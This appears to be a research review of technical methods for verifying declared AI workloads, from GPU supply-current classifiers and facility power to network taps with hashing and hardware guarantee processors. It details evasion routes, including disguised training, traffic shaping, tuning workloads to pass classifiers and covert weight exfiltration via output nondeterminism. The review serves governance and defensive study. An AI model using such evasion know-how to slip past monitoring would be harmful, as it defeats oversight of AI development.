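Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. When they held out one disguise at a time, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to check for the optimizer update. In the examples they give, the disguises made training 28% to 69% slower.

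The inference recordings contained only the reading of prompts, not the generation of text, which takes up much of a real server's time. Reading a prompt is closer to the forward pass of training than generating text is, which made the test harder in one respect. The test did not measure how the classifier would perform on ordinary servers.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without those examples misclassified only 2.4% of these recordings, but it completely missed one run of hidden training. This isn't an exact replication, because Kimpson used a much smaller AI model and a different sampling rate, but the results suggest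 that 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another, even with the same chip.

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what the GPU will do, the monitor records examples of that work, and software flags anything that looks different. The method doesn't try to recognise training, but after learning only from idle periods and inference, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a day of continuous recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

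Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time and only about half an hour was inference, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour of inference. The method also depends on reference recordings that are complete and contain no training. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Including training in the recordings is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

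Checking a workload against its declaration is closer to recognising a known workload than to telling training from inference, since an undeclared physics simulation would set off the alarm too. Kimpson used only one model, with 168 million parameters, so the experiment didn't test unseen models. The same approach could in principle compare link traffic with a declaration, but Kimpson didn't examine communication between chips.

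A monitor might not need a sensor on each GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in a whole facility's power that repeats with each training step. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that took two readings per second. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the monitor detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. LLMPrism found the same repeating steps in network records, so a monitor could check power readings against network records.

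### The missing tests on a link alone

| Study | Task | Signals on a link | Unseen models in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or other work | Two of nine counters | Yes |
| Monfared and colleagues | Whether a GPU is busy | None | No |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Training or inference | All | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | How a training job is divided | All | Yes, customers' own jobs |
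| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work | None | Yes |
| Kimpson | Declared or undeclared work | None | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Training or declared inference | None | Simulated power only |

The current probe can detect training on a single GPU, while the network counter detects only training whose traffic crosses the monitored boundary. PCIe and NVLink carry traffic inside a machine, but nobody appears to have measured how well the traffic on either link alone distinguishes training from inference on unseen models.

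Rahman and Tajdari could test PCIe alone with their existing recordings by retraining their classifier on the two PCIe counters, without the other seven. The classifier might do poorly on a single GPU, because nearly all the extra traffic from training stays in device memory. It could do much better on machines like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, where the GPUs had no NVLink and had to exchange data over PCIe.

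None of these seven studies tried to recognise a particular model or reconstruct its layers from link metadata. The nearest evidence on recognition comes from the contention attacks by Tan and colleagues and in *NVBleed*, whose classifiers chose from a fixed list of 10 or 18 known programs. A monitor with direct access to the traffic should get a cleaner signal than an attacker who can only measure delays. But without a test on models outside the list, we can't tell how often the monitor would mistake a new model for a known one.

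## How a governance monitor's position differs from an attacker's

An attacker's ability to reconstruct a neural network from its traffic doesn't imply that a monitor could use the same traffic to verify what an operator is running. The attacker wants a good guess about one model, whose owner usually isn't trying to mislead anyone. The monitor has to check a claim about everything a machine does, and the operator knows the monitor is watching. In other ways, the monitor's task is much easier.

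### What favours the monitor

A monitor can install equipment openly, before the operator loads any models, whereas an attacker has to get a probe onto the link without permission. A monitor can also ask for changes that an attacker could never get. For example, if the operator encrypts the traffic between accelerators, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the operator could release the keys to chips under its own supervision, or leave confidential computing off during normal use.

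The monitor could also record for months, whereas the analyser in the Hermes experiment ran out of memory after 8 GB. The monitor would see every model load, and it could wait for quiet periods, when message sizes are easiest to interpret.

A monitor can also obtain reference profiles more easily than an attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates classifying a chip's activity from outside measurements as difficult when the opponent is a state, but more feasible if the state grants temporary access to its code, because the monitor then gets correctly labelled examples from the system it has to watch. An attacker usually has to build a library of profiles on other machines, and these may not match the target's.

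The monitor's greatest advantage is a declared workload. If an operator declares that eight GPUs are serving Llama 3 70B in two-byte numbers with a batch of 8, the monitor can calculate in advance that loading the weights will move about 141 GB, and that each step of text generation will need 161 all-reduces with messages of 131,072 bytes. The monitor then only has to compare the traffic with these figures, while an observer with no declaration would have to separate the model's width from the batch size and the precision. If the monitor counted 129 all-reduces per step, which would fit a model with 64 layers, something in the declaration would be wrong. The declaration would also have to cover software settings, since some serving programs split batches and double the count.

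### What favours the operator

In most of the published attacks, the victim ran ordinary software and did not try to disguise its traffic. A monitored operator writes the software and can shape the traffic to hide the architecture. Telekine's traffic shaping made training 10% to 22% slower, which a state might readily accept to keep a training run secret. An agreement could forbid shaping, but the monitor would then have to tell it apart from ordinary engineering. For example, operators save time by using CUDA graphs, which hide individual kernels, and by loading all the weights in one transfer, which hides the sizes of the tensors.

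New kernels cause a similar problem, because a developer that keeps improving its kernels will repeatedly make the monitor's reference profiles outdated, whether or not it means to.

An attacker can also tolerate more error than a monitor can. A thief might be content with the 24 candidate structures that Hua and colleagues found for AlexNet, but a monitor can't accuse a government based on such a list. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 computing clusters, one of which is breaking the rules, with a test that detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other clusters. It should expect about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have roughly a 9% chance of being right.

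Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer who sets off a false alarm may not want to reveal its true workload to prove its innocence. They suggest that it could instead show the monitor a different, harmless workload that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the test is unreliable, but the monitor still wouldn't know what the developer had been running.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that an operator could adjust a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but a state might steal it, and some agreements depend on open methods. Storing the recordings and running improved classifiers on them later may be a better deterrent, because the operator would also have to evade classifiers that don't exist yet.

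Another reason Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to other methods is that even a perfect test for training would be too coarse for a rule that bans only some kinds of training or deployment.

### Why matching traffic doesn't prove a declaration

Traffic that contradicts a declaration shows that something is wrong with the declaration, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is true, because many different workloads produce the same traffic. For example, a copy of Llama 3 70B secretly retrained to remove its safeguards would still fit the declaration described earlier. The operator could also declare a batch of 32 customer requests when eight were its own, perhaps to generate training data for another model. The traffic could have the same sizes and timing as if all 32 had come from customers.

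A stronger test is to re-run parts of the declared workload in a secure facility and compare the results. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into faithfulness, which means that running the declared workload produces the claimed results, and uniqueness, which means that nobody could feasibly have produced such a declaration without running the workload. They explain that re-running a random sample tests only faithfulness.

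They describe several ways an operator could exploit the gap. It could submit "training" code that, instead of learning, overwrites the weights with values hidden in the training data. It could join records from two training runs and present them as one, and a random sample would probably miss the join. It could also declare more computation than it did, for instance by adding calculations that don't affect the result and then not running them, which would free some of its chips for undeclared work.

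The monitor can narrow these options by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, both of which it can verify. It can also check that each saved version of the model has memorised its most recent training data. Baker and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which combination of such checks would be enough. A fixed random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning when the model generates its own training data during training.

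### What a guarantee processor would need to see

The flexHEG reports (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) try to close this gap by giving the monitor's device access to the computation itself. Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of data for a guarantee processor:

- the accelerator's memory, which shows the state of the workload and could confirm claims about the architecture
- the kernels sent to the accelerator, which are informative if the accelerator can be trusted to run them as written
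- the traffic between accelerators
- performance counters
- power use, which is hard to falsify without changing the hardware

They prefer an interlock, a component on the main data path that everything entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through, for two main reasons. First, a single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the larger task is, so the guarantee processor has to monitor how data moves among accelerators. Second, an operator would find it harder to feed false data to a component that the accelerator depends on. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need to know less about the chip.

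This is far more access than link metadata provides. In one version of the scheme, the operator declares every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of each result. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to check the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

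Petrie and Aarne may have underestimated how much data would need to be recorded. They assume that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that describing each takes 1 KB, which comes to 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators. But the synthetic language model that Asad and Grunseid tested needed about 181 kernel launches per step of text generation. At 100 steps per second, the same calculation gives 1.8 TB per second. The log would compress well because each step repeats nearly the same kernels. Petrie and Aarne also already expect the accelerators to share the analysis of large workloads.

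Where the guarantee processor is placed affects what it can monitor and how soon it could be ready. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. A modified network card would be ready sooner, and it could read the accelerator's memory as well as the traffic between machines. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, and when Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked memory reads by other companies' devices. They add that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake those reads. The prototype they mention measures only power.

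### Taps that commit to the contents

Network taps take the opposite approach and leave the accelerators unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, first published in April 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the data that passes. It is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash.

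The monitor receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, then re-runs the computation that supposedly produced the data. The operator can't alter the data after sending the hashes, because the two would no longer match.

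This goes well beyond metadata. Dummy transfers can confuse an observer who sees only sizes and times, but here the operator would also have to explain the dummy data. The device itself shapes the traffic by releasing packets on a fixed schedule and overwriting free header fields, so that the operator can't hide messages in the timing or the headers.

The number of checks depends on how much cheating the monitor wants to catch. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

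1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the monitor has a 96% chance of detecting an operator who misreports 0.1% of records, however many records there are. If the operator misreports only 0.001%, that chance falls to about 3%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 300,000 checks.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the monitor receives, and the operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers for packet headers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to carry a message.

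The design aims to stop the results of secret workloads from getting out, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the workloads themselves. The largest remaining leak arises because re-running a language model doesn't always give exactly the same output. The facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. That is a worst case in which the operator controls every output, and software that makes inference exactly repeatable could shrink the leak. The scheme also assumes that no other communication path exists, and ensuring this would require physical monitoring of the site. Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s,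 while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gbit/s.

### External taps, internal taps and direct access

The case for taps rests mainly on cost and trust. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 256 H100s serving a language model produce less than 1 Gbit/s of external traffic. The components for tapping all the external links would therefore cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, excluding physical security. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to keep complete records of trading. Flawed security features inside AI chips would be much harder to fix than flawed taps. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

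Direct access can reveal computation that never crosses a monitored link. A secret training run could take place entirely within a data centre, and external taps might record only the instructions going in and a small result coming out. Cankaya proposes adding taps to the internal links, at about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. These would switch at random among 256 links and capture perhaps 0.01% of the traffic between accelerators. Even one captured set of gradients is distinctive enough to identify the computation that produced it, and the operator can't predict which set the taps will capture.

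Internal taps still miss some traffic. Accelerators in the same rack often communicate over copper cables, which a passive optical splitter can't tap. Some of Google's accelerator groups contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside one group and send no traffic through a tap placed between groups. Internal taps will miss more traffic as racks grow.

After capturing the traffic, a monitor must still use the captured data and kernels to prove that the cluster ran only the code its operator declared, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. A guarantee processor would face much the same problem, although with more complete data. The two approaches overlap, because a guarantee processor in a network card is a kind of network tap that can also read memory. A monitor could begin with external taps and add deeper access as the hardware becomes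 available.

Confidential computing could undermine both. If the hardware hides the encryption keys even from the operator, nobody can later decrypt the traffic a tap has recorded. Cankaya notes that Google's and AMD's accelerators don't encrypt the links between them, so the problem mainly affects NVIDIA's newer systems.

### What the monitor learns about the operator

A monitor that can check a declared architecture can usually learn an undeclared one, including the model's depth and width. Many developers treat these details as trade secrets, and a rival government might be collecting them. The traffic records would also show how busy the service is and when the developer starts a new training run.

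The simplest protection is to collect less data. A counter that reports only total bytes once per second hides the network's depth, although the exchange of gradients during training may still reveal the number of parameters. Averaging over a whole day would also hide the individual steps, but it would hide violations as well. The run with rare synchronisation that set off Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s alarm sent about 100 GB in total. Averaged over a day, that is about 1.2 MB/s, so a slightly slower run would not trigger the alarm.

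| What the monitor receives | What it could detect | What it would disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alarm when traffic exceeds a limit | Most training that crosses the monitored boundary | That traffic was high |
| Total bytes each second | The same, and changes in activity | How busy the system is, and possibly the parameter count |
| Size and time of every transfer | A false claim about depth, width or the division of work | Much of the architecture |
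| Hashes of external traffic, with later checks | False records of what entered or left | Traffic volume, and contents the monitor can guess |
| A signed certificate from a guarantee processor | Breaches of rules the processor can check | The answer to an agreed question |

Hashing does not fully hide a transfer's contents. A monitor who suspects that the transfer contains a particular file, such as the weights of a public model, can hash that file and look for a match. Cankaya suggests dividing the data in ways that make such guesses impractical. Sending the hashes in batches at fixed intervals would also stop a compromised tap from using their timing to leak secrets.

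Local processing offers the best balance in principle. Each guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for its part of a workload, and the system would combine them into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. The details would never leave the data centre. But if the monitor could choose a new limit for each question, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the possible range to about a thousandth of its original size, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

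This approach also works only for rules that a processor can check. Petrie and colleagues think it unlikely that a device could determine compliance entirely on its own, because malicious intent isn't visible on a chip and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough. They expect that operators will have to share some information with the authorities. Early versions would probably also need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns the devices and where they are.
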